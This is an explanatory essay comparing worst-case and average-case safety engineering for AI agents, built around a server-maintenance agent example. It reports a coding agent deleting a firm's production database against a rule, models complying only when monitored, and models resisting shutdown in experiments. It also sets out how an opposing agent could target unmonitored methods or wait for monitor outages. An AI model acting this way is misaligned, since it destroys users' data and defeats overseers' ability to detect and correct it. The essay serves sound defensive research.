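# Worst-case and average-case safety engineering for AI: defending against opposition and against accidents

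## Accidents, opponents and two engineering traditions

Worst-case and average-case safety engineering are two ways of keeping an AI system from doing harm that nobody intended. Average-case engineering weights the harm from each possible failure by its likelihood and tries to reduce the total. In worst-case engineering, the aim is to find the most damaging thing that could happen, within some stated limits, and rule it out. Both approaches are older than AI. Designers of reliable software plan mostly for random faults, while designers of secure software plan for an attacker who is looking for faults to exploit. Both approaches are relevant to AI because an AI system can do damage by working against the people who check it or by pursuing its task without regard for what it breaks. A defence that works well against one of these problems may do little about the other.

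### Agents, overseers and misalignment

An *AI agent* is an AI system that plans and carries out a task of several steps, using tools, with little or no human oversight. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) give roughly this definition in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and their examples include creating files and taking actions on the web. A person usually reads a chatbot's wrong answer before anything happens, but an agent's wrong step takes effect directly, and Bengio and colleagues warn that nobody may have the chance to step in. Casper, Mindermann and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, report that companies' use of agents rose sharply in 2025 and kept rising into early 2026, while the agents became more autonomous.

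In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database (the live one, on which customers depend) and the backups of PocketOS, a small firm that makes software for car rental companies. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, did this with one call to the firm's cloud provider. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the deletion took nine seconds, and some rental companies then could not find the records of people arriving to collect a car. Geo News' *AI agent goes rogue, deletes entire production database of company* adds that the agent was on a routine task and broke a rule against running destructive commands the user had not requested, and that the firm recovered its data two days later.

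The agent later generated an explanation saying that it had guessed instead of verifying. This is weak evidence about the cause, since a language model can write a plausible account of its own conduct whether or not the account is true. But neither outlet describes any attempt to hide the deletion or get around a check, so based on their reports, it looks like carelessness with a very powerful tool.

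The *overseer* of an AI system is the set of people and automated checks that test, watch and correct it. At a firm like PocketOS, that might be an engineer who reads the logs, a set of tests that the agent must pass before it touches live data, and a program that can block a command. Casper and colleagues report that leading developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, including in safety evaluations, and that human operators may therefore struggle to understand and verify the oversight. Developers do this partly because people find it hard to supervise a system more capable than they are. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which sets out Google DeepMind's thinking on severe risks, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) expect this to get harder as the capability gap widens, and they do not rely on human overseers alone for sufficiently powerful systems.

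Bengio and colleagues define a *misaligned* system as one with a propensity to use its capabilities in ways that conflict with human intentions, values or norms. This broad definition covers an agent that openly harms something its users care about, as well as one that conceals what it is doing or behaves well only while someone is watching. An engineer most needs to know which kind of agent to expect, because it would be odd to guard against both in the same way.

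An *adversarial failure* is harm from an AI that chooses its actions based on what its overseers would notice or stop, and acts to defeat them. An *indifferent failure* is harm that an AI causes because its objective gives the damaged thing no weight, without trying to defeat a check. For example, if an agent told to free disk space erases the customer archive because the archive is large, the failure is indifferent. It becomes adversarial if the agent first switches off the log so that the reviewer won't see the erasure. Neither term requires the AI to have feelings or hold a grudge. The exact boundary between them needs more care than these short definitions can give.

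Bengio and colleagues define risk as the combination of the probability and the severity of a harm. The most common way to combine them is the *expected loss*, the sum of all possible losses, each multiplied by its probability. The *worst-case loss* is the largest loss possible within a stated set of conditions or opponent's choices. A shopkeeper who forgets to lock the back door one night a year has a small expected loss from burglars who try doors at random, but a worst-case loss equal to the whole stock. If the stated set includes burglars with bulldozers, locking the door hardly reduces the worst-case loss. A designer who doesn't state what the opponent can do therefore can't tell when a defence is good enough.

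### Murphy's computer and Satan's computer

*Programming Satan's Computer* (Anderson and Needham, 1995) is the classic statement of the difference between the two traditions. It concerns cryptographic protocols, the short exchanges of messages by which computers on a network establish each other's identity. Although such a protocol may have only two to five messages, people kept finding errors in well-known protocols years after publication. Anderson and Needham attributed this to the presence of an opponent who can alter messages at will. They compared a network under such an opponent's control to a computer whose answers are "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment". They called this Satan's computer, and hoped that lessons from programming it would help with the more common problem of programming Murphy's computer, where faults are accidental.

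Murphy's name comes from the saying that whatever can go wrong will go wrong. Anderson and Needham left his computer largely undefined, but the security writer Bruce Schneier described the contrast a few years later in *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson* (Schneier, 2001). A program on Murphy's computer has to work despite random errors and mistakes, while a program on Satan's has to work despite an intelligent opponent who keeps trying to make it fail in the worst way at the worst time.

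One of the protocols that failed was Needham's own, which he and Michael Schroeder published in 1978. The attack on it came to light seventeen years later. Anderson and Needham introduce the idea with the mathematician John Conway's trick for beating a grandmaster at postal chess, which is to play two grandmasters at once, white against one and black against the other, and relay their moves between them.

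In the protocol, Alice opens a conversation by sending a random number and her name, encrypted so that only the recipient can read them. The recipient proves his identity by returning her number along with a new random number of his own, and Alice proves hers by sending that second number back. Suppose Alice opens a conversation with Charlie, who is dishonest. Charlie decrypts her message, encrypts it again for Bob and passes it on, so Bob thinks that Alice has contacted him. Bob replies with both numbers, encrypted for Alice. Charlie cannot read this reply, so he forwards it to Alice, who takes it for Charlie's answer, decrypts it and sends Bob's number back to Charlie. Charlie then sends the number to Bob, who concludes that he is talking to Alice.

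Nothing in this sequence malfunctions. Alice and Bob follow the rules throughout, and the encryption holds. It is hard to see how noise on the line could have produced the same result, which is probably why years of study and use had not exposed the flaw. Once someone has seen the problem, it is easy to fix by putting the parties' names explicitly in the messages.

The same paper describes prepayment electricity meters that run on tokens customers buy in a shop. The designers of one system protected the value stored in the token but forgot to protect the tariff code, which sets the price of a unit. A person could therefore make a token with a tariff of a fraction of a cent per kilowatt hour and keep the meter running almost indefinitely. Accidental damage would very rarely have produced a token with a valid value and a near-zero tariff, and it would have cost the utility only one household's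 electricity, but a fraudster would make exactly that kind of token on purpose.

More of the same protection would not necessarily have helped. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, illustrate this with two ways of checking that a message has arrived intact. The sender can attach a checksum, a short number computed from the message by a public rule. The recipient applies the same rule, and if noise has changed the message, the two numbers will usually differ. A forger can easily defeat this check by changing the message and computing a new checksum to match. A longer checksum would catch more accidental errors but would not stop the forger, who could still compute it using the public rule. To guard against forgery, the sender needs a message authentication code, which looks much like a checksum but requires a secret key to compute.

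The two computers therefore require different work from a designer. Programming Murphy's mostly means finding out which faults occur and how often, under conditions close to real use, and then making them rarer or less harmful. A fault that almost never occurs can wait, unless it would cause serious harm. The work is also easier because random faults do not adapt to defences, so repairing one weakness does not make another more likely to cause a failure.

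A designer loses that comfort on Satan's computer, because the opponent reacts. Schneier advises working out how something can be made not to work. The designer needs a *threat model* to do this, which is a statement of what the opponent wants, knows and can do. Anderson and Needham make a related demand, which they call the explicitness principle. Designers should state their starting assumptions and goals, and messages should include names and other essentials instead of leaving the recipient to infer them. They acknowledge that this has limits, because anyone can check that a protocol avoids the familiar mistakes, but every so often somebody comes up with a new one.

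Anderson and his co-workers surveyed failures in banking systems and utility meters and found that the great majority of real security failures came from people opportunistically exploiting blunders in design and management. Very few people attacked the encryption directly. One large British bank wrote each customer's encrypted PIN on the card's magnetic strip without linking it to the account number. A criminal with a card-encoding machine noticed that he could put someone else's account number on his own card and withdraw their money with his own PIN. This was a security problem because he was looking for a flaw, and could repeat the trick and teach it to others.

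### An opponent inside the system

The distinction between safety and security does not apply neatly when the opponent is an AI. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026), a proposal about Chinese technical vocabulary, cites Bloomfield and Rushby's formula that safety concerns the harm a system does to its environment, and security the harm the environment does to the system. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi et al., 2024) draws the traditional line similarly, with security as protection against malicious outsiders. An AI that works against its overseers has features of both problems. It harms its environment, as in a safety problem, but it is also an opponent that adapts to the defences, and unlike an outsider it already has valid access to the system.

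Researchers differ on how to classify misaligned AI. Lin and colleagues put misaligned objectives under safety, alongside software bugs and specification errors, as a failure without malice. Shah and colleagues describe a misaligned AI as an adversary, and borrow from computer security the idea of treating it as an untrusted insider, much as a bank must allow for a dishonest employee. The second approach seems more useful for choosing a defence, at least where the AI really does act against the checks on it. The designer has to know whether the failure will change when the defence changes.

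However, Shah and colleagues' categories do not quite settle how to classify harm caused by an indifferent agent, which could be misalignment or a mistake depending on whether the agent foresaw it. They count an AI as misaligned whenever it knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend, even if it makes no effort to hide the harm. They call the harm a mistake if the AI did not foresee it, as when an agent running a power grid overloads a transmission line because it does not know the line needs maintenance.

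"An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security" treats mistakes as a fairly minor concern. It argues that where there is no adversary, standard safety engineering such as testing can drastically reduce the risk, and has already made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely. It concedes that this is partly because it sets a very high bar for "severe", counting only harm on a scale that affects humanity. The argument is much less reassuring for a company worried about its customer records.

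### The server-maintenance example

Suppose a company hands the upkeep of its servers to an AI agent. The agent does 10,000 maintenance jobs a month, such as clearing full disks, installing updates and moving files from an old machine to a new one. There are 100,000 ways to do a job, each a particular sequence of commands. Five of them destroy records that no backup can restore. The loss at PocketOS, by contrast, turned out not to be permanent. The company's engineers do not know which five sequences are destructive. To oversee the agent, they have a set of tests it had to pass before starting work, a *monitor* (here a program that reads the agent's commands and can block them), and a few staff who investigate whatever the monitor flags.

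Two different kinds of agent could be doing this work. The first has an objective that counts finished jobs and gives the records no weight, so it chooses how to do each job without regard to the records or the monitor. The second has a further aim that losing the records would serve. It searches for one of the five ways that destroy them, behaves well during the tests, and waits for a job on which the monitor is likely to miss what it does. The servers are the same in both cases, and so is the damage if one of the five ways is carried out. But the likelihood of that damage, and how far the company can trust its tests to warn of it, depend on which agent the company has.

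The natural proposal is to match the defence to the agent, using security methods against opposition, and reliability methods and limits on impact against indifference. The match may not be exact. Anderson and Needham thought that studying malicious opponents would also help people who face only ordinary faults, in which case security methods would have some value against indifference too. A company may also be unable to tell which of the two agents it has installed, particularly if the adversarial one behaves well under test. But the proposal is definite enough to test against the evidence.

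## What makes an AI failure adversarial

A company that cannot tell which of the two maintenance agents it has installed could start by changing which machines it monitors. Suppose it monitors every command on the old machines but none on the new ones. The agent that only counts finished jobs will destroy records on both sets of machines at about the same rate, because its objective doesn't depend on the monitor. The agent whose goal is to destroy records will avoid destroying them on the old machines and do so on the new ones. If the company then moves the monitor to the new machines and this agent detects the change, the damage should move to the old machines.

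Moving the monitor tests the first half of the definition of an adversarial failure, that the AI's choice of action depends on what its overseers would notice or stop. The company keeps the task fixed and sees whether the harmful behaviour moves to wherever the monitor is absent. This test only works if the agent can notice the change. Counting the destructive commands the agent attempts is better than counting the records it destroys, because a monitor that blocks such commands will reduce the losses whether or not the agent is adversarial.

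### Behaviour that depends on being watched

Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues (2026), in *Training Natural Schemers*, quantified the result of this kind of test as the *oversight flip*, the rate at which a model complies with a rule when monitored minus the rate when unmonitored. In one of their three settings, the model sells subscriptions, and the company's playbook tells it to push the paid plan even on customers who need only the free one. The researchers gave the model the aim of helping as many people as possible over time, then rewarded it for doing its tasks well and obeying company rules. The flip in this setting rose from 0.10 to 0.95, so after training the model pushed the paid plan nearly always when it had evidence of a reviewer and hardly ever otherwise. In the other two settings, the flip rose from 0.01 to 0.61 and from 0.18 to 0.43.

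No malice was involved. In one part of its written reasoning, the model weighed the harm of overcharging a nonprofit against the harm to future customers if the company took the model out of service for breaking the rule. Many people would prefer what the model did when unobserved, but the company could not have learned of that behavior by watching its sales agent.

However, a flip does not prove evasion. In the sales setting, before the final training, a comparison model without the implanted aim pushed the paid plan 47% of the time when monitored and 12% when not. That flip of 0.35 was larger than the purpose-built model's 0.10. Yet when another language model classified the comparison model's reasoning by motive, it labelled most of the compliance under monitoring as plain rule-following. Perhaps the mention of a reviewer simply acted as a reminder of the rule. For this reason, Mitrani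 Hadida and colleagues treat the motive labels as part of the measurement, though they have not yet validated their classifiers against human labels.

The wording of a test can also mislead. If only the monitored version mentions observation, the model may be reacting to the vocabulary. *AI Knows When It's Being Watched* (2026) describes an experiment that guards against this. The researchers kept the task description the same and told the unmonitored model that nobody was observing, recording or evaluating it, so the same words appeared in both versions.

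### Working out what the agent is after

It may be possible to test the second half of the criterion, that the AI selects the action *because* it defeats detection, without inspecting the AI's internals. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, define intention in a way that an outsider can test from behaviour. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if another action would become just as good for it once that action was guaranteed to produce the same outcome. In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will destroy Alice's car. He would leave the garage alone if the insurer were going to pay anyway, but he would still burn it down if the car were going to be destroyed anyway. He therefore intends the payout but not the loss of the car, although he foresaw both.

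Suppose the maintenance agent deletes the monitor's log. The company could ensure that nobody will read the log and that the agent knows this. An agent that was deleting the log to free disk space would still have a reason to do so, but one that was hiding something would not. If the agent had both reasons, it might keep deleting the log until the company also provided the disk space. Ward and colleagues refine their definition to cover such cases by letting an agent intend several outcomes together.

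### Knowing about a harm is different from hiding it

Google DeepMind instead distinguishes misalignment from mistakes by whether the AI knew that it would cause the harm. Shah and colleagues use "know" very broadly. They count an AI as knowing whenever the harm has an *intrinsic reason*, meaning a factor that the AI could in principle predict and that is therefore present in the system or its training, even if the AI can't put it into words. A model that rejects loan applicants because of their minority status is misaligned on this definition, even if the bias is only a learned statistical pattern. A joke about death that the AI tells to someone who, unknown to it, is at a funeral is a mistake, because the harm comes from surroundings the AI had no information about.

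Neither definition mentions the check. Shah and colleagues give "the AI is an adversary" as the key driver of misalignment risk, but a misaligned AI can be indifferent instead. The biased loan model is misaligned but does not resist anyone. The same is true of a maintenance agent that notes in its report that the archive is the only copy and deletes it, but would have stopped if anyone had objected.

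An agent can also knowingly act to defeat its overseer without realizing that it will do harm. Suppose it switches off a monitor that it takes to be faulty, then erases files that it wrongly believes to be duplicates. The loss is probably still a mistake by DeepMind's definition.

Samuel Albanie, a co-author of the DeepMind paper, told the podcast host Daniel Filan in *Samuel Albanie on DeepMind's AGI Safety Approach* that the paper's risk areas can overlap and do not cover every risk, and that they are mainly useful for organising countermeasures. For that purpose, it matters a great deal whether a misaligned AI hides what it knows. Shah and colleagues propose, for example, that the overseer ask the AI to describe the main side effects of its plan. This could be enough to prevent a harm that the agent knows about and has no reason to conceal, but it does nothing about a harm the agent is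 unaware of. An opposing agent may lie, and the overseer then has to find signs of the lie in the model's internal processing.

### How indifference can turn into opposition

An agent that gives people no weight has no reason to oppose them until they get in its way. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyzes when such an agent would benefit from resisting. In the paper's model, a robot has a plan worth some amount *U*. The robot can carry out the plan at once, bypassing the human; announce the plan and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off; or switch itself off, which is worth 0.

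Suppose the maintenance agent is certain that its plan is worth 10, and regards the engineer as part of the environment that happens to stop one plan in five. Waiting is then worth 0.8 × 10 = 8, and bypassing the engineer is worth 10. If the engineer allows the plan with a fixed probability *p*, waiting is worth *pU*, which never exceeds the larger of *U* and 0, so the agent never does better by waiting. This result requires no survival instinct or dislike of the engineer.

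The calculation changes if the agent is trying to serve the engineer and is unsure what she wants. Suppose it thinks there is an 80% chance that its plan is worth 10 to her and a 20% chance that it is worth −30. Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2. If she would stop the plan only when it is bad, waiting for her decision is worth 8, so the agent gains 6 by leaving its off switch alone. But this depends on her judgement. If she decides by tossing a coin, waiting is worth only 1, and the agent does better by acting at once. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch.

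The model includes no penalty for disabling the switch and assumes that the agent understands its situation. Outside the model, an indifferent agent will become a lasting opponent only if it meets several conditions.

To resist correction strategically, an AI has to plan far enough ahead to foresee that correction will block its goal. An agent that cannot do this will carry on until somebody stops it, though it might still have evasive habits if training rewarded them. Shah and colleagues imagine a coding system that earns reward for each change its developers deploy, and so learns to take shortcuts where reviewers are unlikely to notice. It inserts a vulnerability that lets it deploy code without review only later, when it has more permissions and less supervision. The early shortcuts already depend on what reviewers are likely to notice, but they don't require a long-range plan.

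The agent also needs a model of its overseer. If it cannot predict which destructive commands the monitor would miss, it cannot favour them, and any harm it causes will be unrelated to the monitor's weaknesses.

Finally, its goal has to outlast the task. An agent whose only goal is to finish the current job may resist being interrupted, but it has no reason to behave well in testing so that it can act months later. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) discusses an experiment that may show this short-lived resistance. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that requesting the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 managed to continue in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to comply with shutdown cut this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers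 at Google DeepMind then found that the resistance disappeared in three leading models when the instructions also explained how to comply. This looks more like an effort to finish the assigned problems than a lasting goal, although the Grok 4 result suggests that a plain instruction is not always enough.

Philosophers disagree about how often the premises will hold. The standard argument, known as *instrumental convergence*, is that staying in operation helps with almost any goal, so agents with very different goals will tend to avoid shutdown. Elliott Thornley has proved a version of this. Under six assumptions, an agent that prefers the outcome it expects if its shutdown button stays unpressed will reliably act to keep the button from being pressed. *The Law of Stop* (2026) points out that, in Thornley's results, patience and the ability to discriminate among options make an agent more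 useful but can also strengthen its incentive to manipulate the button.

Thorstad replies that something can help with one of an agent's goals without helping with its goals as a whole, which might include respect for what people want. One of Thornley's six assumptions is that the agent cares only about results, not whether it tampered with the shutdown button. An agent that respected people's wishes would not fit this assumption once asked to stop. The request would also be evidence that something was going wrong. Thorstad compares such an agent to a dog that would rather eat what it has found in the street but drops it when told to.

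This objection to the claim that most agents will resist seems right, though it does not affect what an agent would do if it gave its overseer's wishes no weight. But an agent can be indifferent to customer records and still stop when an engineer tells it to, so indifference to the thing it damages leads to opposition only if the agent also gives no weight to correction.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) finds at least some truth in the related claim that agents will seek power. But he thinks the claim may predict little about an agent whose final goals are unknown, unless the agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) adds that one well-known set of theorems supports a conclusion about avoiding shutdown, which falls short of the catastrophic pursuit of a goal.

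### Selection without an opponent

Harm can be very likely even when nothing is trying to cause it. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, distinguishes this from opposition in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (2021). If an AI is searching for a harmful action that ten clever reviewers will miss, the rarity of such actions offers little protection, because the AI is looking for exactly those. If a process that isn't aiming for any particular outcome picks from options that happen to be mostly bad, the danger may be just as great, but it depends on how common the bad options are.

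Shlegeris applies the distinction to training. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model step by step to improve its score, does not select for dangerous models. If half the models it might find were safe, the developer would have an even chance of getting a safe one. But once a misaligned model exists, blocking some of the ways it could get past the tests achieves little, because it will use another. How to answer someone who calls a feared action far-fetched therefore depends on whether an opponent is selecting for far-fetched actions. If so, the sceptic needs to argue that no harmful action exists or that the opponent could not find one. If there is no opponent, the two sides should argue about how likely the action is.

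Training can nevertheless produce behaviour that looks like evasion in an agent that has no representation of the monitor. Suppose the company retrains its agent every month and penalises it for each command the monitor flags. Training will remove the destructive habits that the monitor detects and leave the ones it misses. After a year, the agent may be destroying records almost entirely in ways the monitor cannot detect. Shah and colleagues caution against using a monitor as a training signal, because the AI might learn to hide its bad behaviour instead of giving it up. Changing what the monitor covers would help to distinguish habit from opposition. An agent acting from habit would behave the same way until the next round of training, whereas an opposing agent would adjust as soon as it learned of the change.

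Training can also fail to stop a model from being adversarial. Mitrani Hadida and colleagues scored their model only on monitored tasks, so the honest policy of always complying earned the same reward as complying only when watched.

Goodhart's law helps to sort these cases. It says that a measure tends to stop tracking what people care about once they use it to select or control. This could happen if the company tried a hundred versions of its agent and kept the one that set off the fewest alarms. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways a measure can fail like this.

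The *regressional*, *extremal* and *causal* variants don't require an opponent. In the regressional variant, the winning version will owe part of its score to luck. If luck and real carefulness contribute equally to the spread of scores, and both follow a bell curve, a version that scores 20 points above average will typically be only 10 points more careful than average. In the extremal variant, selection reaches a region where the old relationship between score and carefulness no longer holds. The version that sets off the fewest alarms might be one that packs its commands into scripts too long for the monitor to read. The causal variant comes from the company's own intervention. For example, raising the threshold for an alarm lowers the count without protecting any records.

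The *adversarial* variant requires another agent, with its own goal and some knowledge of the measure. In Manheim and Garrabrant's simplest model, the overseer's score equals the true goal plus an error, *X*. The agent makes what it wants coincide with a high *X*, where the score overstates the true goal. Over all cases this gains the agent nothing, because *X* is negative as often as it is positive. But the overseer then keeps the high-scoring cases, where *X* tends to be high, and so unwittingly selects what the agent wanted.

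Such an agent need not be hostile. Manheim and Garrabrant retell a possibly apocryphal story in which British authorities in India paid a bounty for dead cobras, and people began breeding cobras just to collect the money. But the agent does need some ability. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) examined what happens when a language model is trained hard against an imperfect automated grader. Its experiments were not expected to capture the adversarial variant, because the models were considered too weak to manipulate the grader. The paper notes that its results might break down once models become strong enough.

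### Error, side effect, recklessness and opposition

*Reckless task pursuit* is the hardest kind of failure to classify as adversarial or accidental. A reckless agent has no goal beyond its task, but continues with the task despite signs that doing so may cause harm. The agent at PocketOS may be an example, as it broke a rule against destructive commands but apparently did not try to get around a check.

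Suppose the monitor blocks a reckless agent's command, and the agent tries another that the monitor does not recognise. If the agent would have tried that command next whether or not the monitor covered it, the failure is still indifferent. If it chose the command because the monitor did not cover it, that step is adversarial, even though the agent's only goal is to finish the job.

The table compares the four cases, using an agent whose task is to free disk space.

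| Case | What the AI knows | What it aims at | Does it respond to the check? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error | It does not know that the action will do harm | The task | No | It erases the archive in the belief that a copy exists |
| Side effect | It may or may not know of the harm, to which its objective gives no weight | The task | No, the harm is as likely with the monitor as without it | It erases the archive because the archive is large |
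| Reckless task pursuit | It has signs that harm is likely | The task, despite the signs | Only as an obstacle; it may try another method if blocked, but does not choose one for being unmonitored | It reads a warning that no backup exists and erases the archive anyway |
| Opposition | It can predict what the overseer would notice or stop | Something the overseer would block, which may be no more than finishing the job | Yes, the harm moves to where the check is absent | It erases archives only on machines the monitor does not cover |

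## How an opponent changes the calculation of risk

The engineers can estimate how often an indifferent maintenance agent will happen to choose one of the five destructive methods among the 100,000 available to it, but if the agent is looking for one of the five, they also need to know what it can find out about their defences.

### Two objectives

Call the company's defence *d*, the agent's method *a*, and the resulting loss *L*(*d*, *a*). In average-case engineering, the designer estimates the probability *p*(*a*) that the agent will use each method, then picks the defence with the smallest expected loss:

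> minimise over *d*: the sum, over all methods *a*, of *p*(*a*) × *L*(*d*, *a*)

In worst-case engineering, the designer picks the defence for which the largest loss is smallest:

> minimise over *d*: the maximum, over all methods *a* open to the agent, of *L*(*d*, *a*)

The second formula contains no probabilities, which is useful against an opponent whose choices may have no stable frequency. But a method the agent would almost never use then counts as much as one it uses every day. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace the first approach to work by Beale and Dantzig in 1955 and the second to Soyster in 1973. They warn that the second can be too conservative for practical use, because it treats all possibilities alike and depends only on the worst.

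Security engineers have traditionally planned for the worst case. They imagine an attacker with extraordinary abilities, look for any attack that would work, and treat the system as insecure if they find one, according to Böhme and Moore's *A Brief Introduction to Information Security* (2013). Böhme and Moore think game theory is the better tool for modelling an opponent who adapts, and describe preparing for the worst case as a simpler substitute.

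### The server example in numbers

Suppose first that the agent is indifferent and equally likely to use any of the 100,000 methods. Its chance of destroying records on a given job is 5 in 100,000, or 0.00005. Over 10,000 jobs, the company should expect 10,000 × 0.00005 = 0.5 disasters a month. The chance of at least one disaster in a month is 1 − (1 − 0.00005)^10,000, or about 39%. The chance is below 50% because some months will have more than one.

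The engineers now add a check that blocks four of the five destructive methods. The expected number of disasters falls to 0.1 a month, and the chance of at least one falls to just under 10%. Each method they block lowers the expected number by 0.1, so they can start with whichever is easiest to block.

An opponent that knows what the check covers will use the fifth method and succeed, so blocking the other four gains the company nothing. Blocking the fifth as well would remove the whole risk. If the opponent knows the five methods but not which of them the check covers, it has to guess, and it will succeed one time in five. The odds are one in five only if it gets a single attempt, perhaps because staff investigate the blocked command and take the agent out of service. If it could pass off each blocked command as carelessness and try another, it would find the gap within five attempts.

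The worst-case loss is the same for all these agents, because any of them could destroy the records until the engineers block the fifth method. The worst case therefore bounds the damage without predicting it. With the check in place, the indifferent agent will take ten months on average to destroy the records.

The difference between certain success and one chance in five comes entirely from what the opponent knows. If *k* is the probability that it knows where the gap is, its chance of success is *k* + (1 − *k*)/5. At *k* = 0.5, this is 60%. The company could reduce the risk considerably by keeping the check's coverage secret, even if it never blocks the fifth method.

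The figures for the indifferent agent depend heavily on the assumption that it uses every method equally often. If one of the destructive methods is also the fastest, an agent rewarded for speed may use it on most jobs. The engineers would need to measure how often the agent uses each method, because the share of methods that are destructive could be very different from the share of jobs on which the agent uses one.

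Assuming a fixed probability of failure can also make a test result look much more reassuring than it is. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a coding assistant that has an even chance of being misaligned. If a misaligned assistant wrote vulnerable code 1% of the time, independently on each task, it would almost certainly do so at least once in 1,000 tests. A clean record would therefore bring the odds that the assistant is misaligned below 1 in 20,000. But if a misaligned assistant can recognise the tests and behave well in them, both kinds of assistant will pass, so the odds stay even.

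### When the hazard can respond to the analysis

*Probabilistic risk assessment* is the standard way to do the average-case calculation for a complicated system. Analysts break a possible accident down into smaller events, estimate the probability of each, and combine them. The best-known early example is the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) considers the method a poor fit for AI without significant adaptation, because analysts must specify most of the ways a system can fail in advance. The company's engineers would have this difficulty even with an indifferent agent, because they do not know which five methods are destructive.

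Risk is also harder to estimate when the hazard can reason. In *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, Brown and Cox (2011) argue that the US Department of Homeland Security was mistaken to use probabilistic risk assessment to estimate the danger from terrorists. In one of their examples, experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely, and the attacker sees the ranking. He avoids the top two, for which the defender may be prepared, and the bottom two, which probably would not work, and chooses the one in the middle. The ranking is now wrong because he saw it, and the attacks that the experts thought most likely have no chance of happening. Another attacker might trust the experts and attempt whichever attack they think is most likely to succeed. A random ranking would then be just as accurate as theirs, because he would follow that one too.

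The maintenance agent could be in the same position as these attackers if the company keeps its list of known weaknesses on the servers the agent maintains.

Timing creates a similar problem. Brown and Cox point out that the chance an attack succeeds, given that it occurs, depends on how long the attacker will wait for a good opportunity. Suppose the monitor misses 5% of destructive commands on average, mostly during short outages. An indifferent agent will get about 5% of its destructive commands through. A patient opponent that can detect an outage will wait for one, and its success rate could be close to 100%.

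Secrecy does not fully solve the problem, because the attacker may do his own research. In Brown and Cox's main example, attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B a 60% chance. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded against an undefended target. The defender can concentrate her resources on one target, which reduces deaths there to 100,000, or split them between the two, which reduces deaths at either to 200,000. The attacker can make only one attempt and wants only to succeed. On these figures, he should choose B, and the obvious response is to defend only against B.

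Now suppose the attacker can find out beforehand whether B will work. There is a 60% chance that it will, and if so, he uses it. Otherwise, he tries A, which succeeds 30% of the time. Defending only B saves 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 lives on average, while splitting the defence saves 0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000. The defender's original probabilities were correct, but they did not cover what the attacker would know when he chose.

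The attacker's research matters only if it could change his choice. If the most he could learn was that B's chance of success was 40% or 80%, and A's 25% or 35%, he would choose B whatever he found, and defending only B would be right. Brown and Cox also consider an attacker who can find out for certain whether each attack will work, and who uses A if both will work. Their numbers imply the following expected deaths.

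| Defence | Attacker learns nothing useful | Attacker can research B | Attacker can research both | Largest of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything on A | 600,000 | 612,000 | 450,000 | 612,000 |
| Everything on B | 60,000 | 180,000 | 342,000 | 342,000 |
| Split between them | 120,000 | 144,000 | 144,000 | 144,000 |

In Brown and Cox's example, an attacker who can research both attacks may find that neither is worth attempting, so the chance of an attack falls from 100% to 72%. They say that the defender's risk is therefore lowest in this case, but the chance of a *successful* attack is 72% if he can research both attacks or only B, and 60% if he can learn nothing useful. An attacker who knows more makes fewer failed attempts in this example, which helps the defender only if failed attempts harm her.

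Past results can mislead for a related reason. In another of their examples, skilled attackers succeeded 50% of the time with type A attacks and 91% with type B, although they tried B only eleven times. Unskilled attackers succeeded 5% of the time with A and 10% with B. Yet A looks like the weak point overall, with a 46% success rate compared with 11% for B, because nearly all the skilled attackers chose A and most of the unskilled ones chose B. If the defender strengthens A and the attackers move to B, each group's success rate will roughly double.

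### Putting probabilities on an opponent

Brown and Cox were responding to a 2010 article by Ezell, Bennett and colleagues, *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*, which defends applying these methods to terrorism. Ezell and colleagues multiply the probability of an attack by the probability that it succeeds and by its consequences, and regard the result as a useful first indicator of risk. They argue that every probability depends on what the person assigning it knows, whether the event is a terrorist attack, a natural disaster or an engineering failure.

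Ezell later objected that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know, and that Brown and Cox had not shown that their methods would work beyond toy examples. In *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, Brown and Cox (2011) replied that analysts cannot account for knowledge they do not have, and that one small counterexample can refute a general claim. They also questioned how well experts can predict conflict. In one US forecasting project, simple models that relied largely on recent events came close to the target of 80% accuracy, but a model that only projects the recent past forward will miss the start and end of every conflict.

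Brown and Cox seem right that multiplying the three numbers can give bad advice, but that doesn't mean a defender should avoid putting probabilities on an opponent. Suppose she thinks the attacker can either research B or learn nothing useful. By the table's figures, she should defend only B if she thinks the chance he learns nothing is above 37.5%, and otherwise split her resources. So she needs a probability for what he knows, and Brown and Cox accept that analysts can model what an attacker might learn. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether experts should estimate the chance of an attack directly or work it out by analyzing the attacker's decision.

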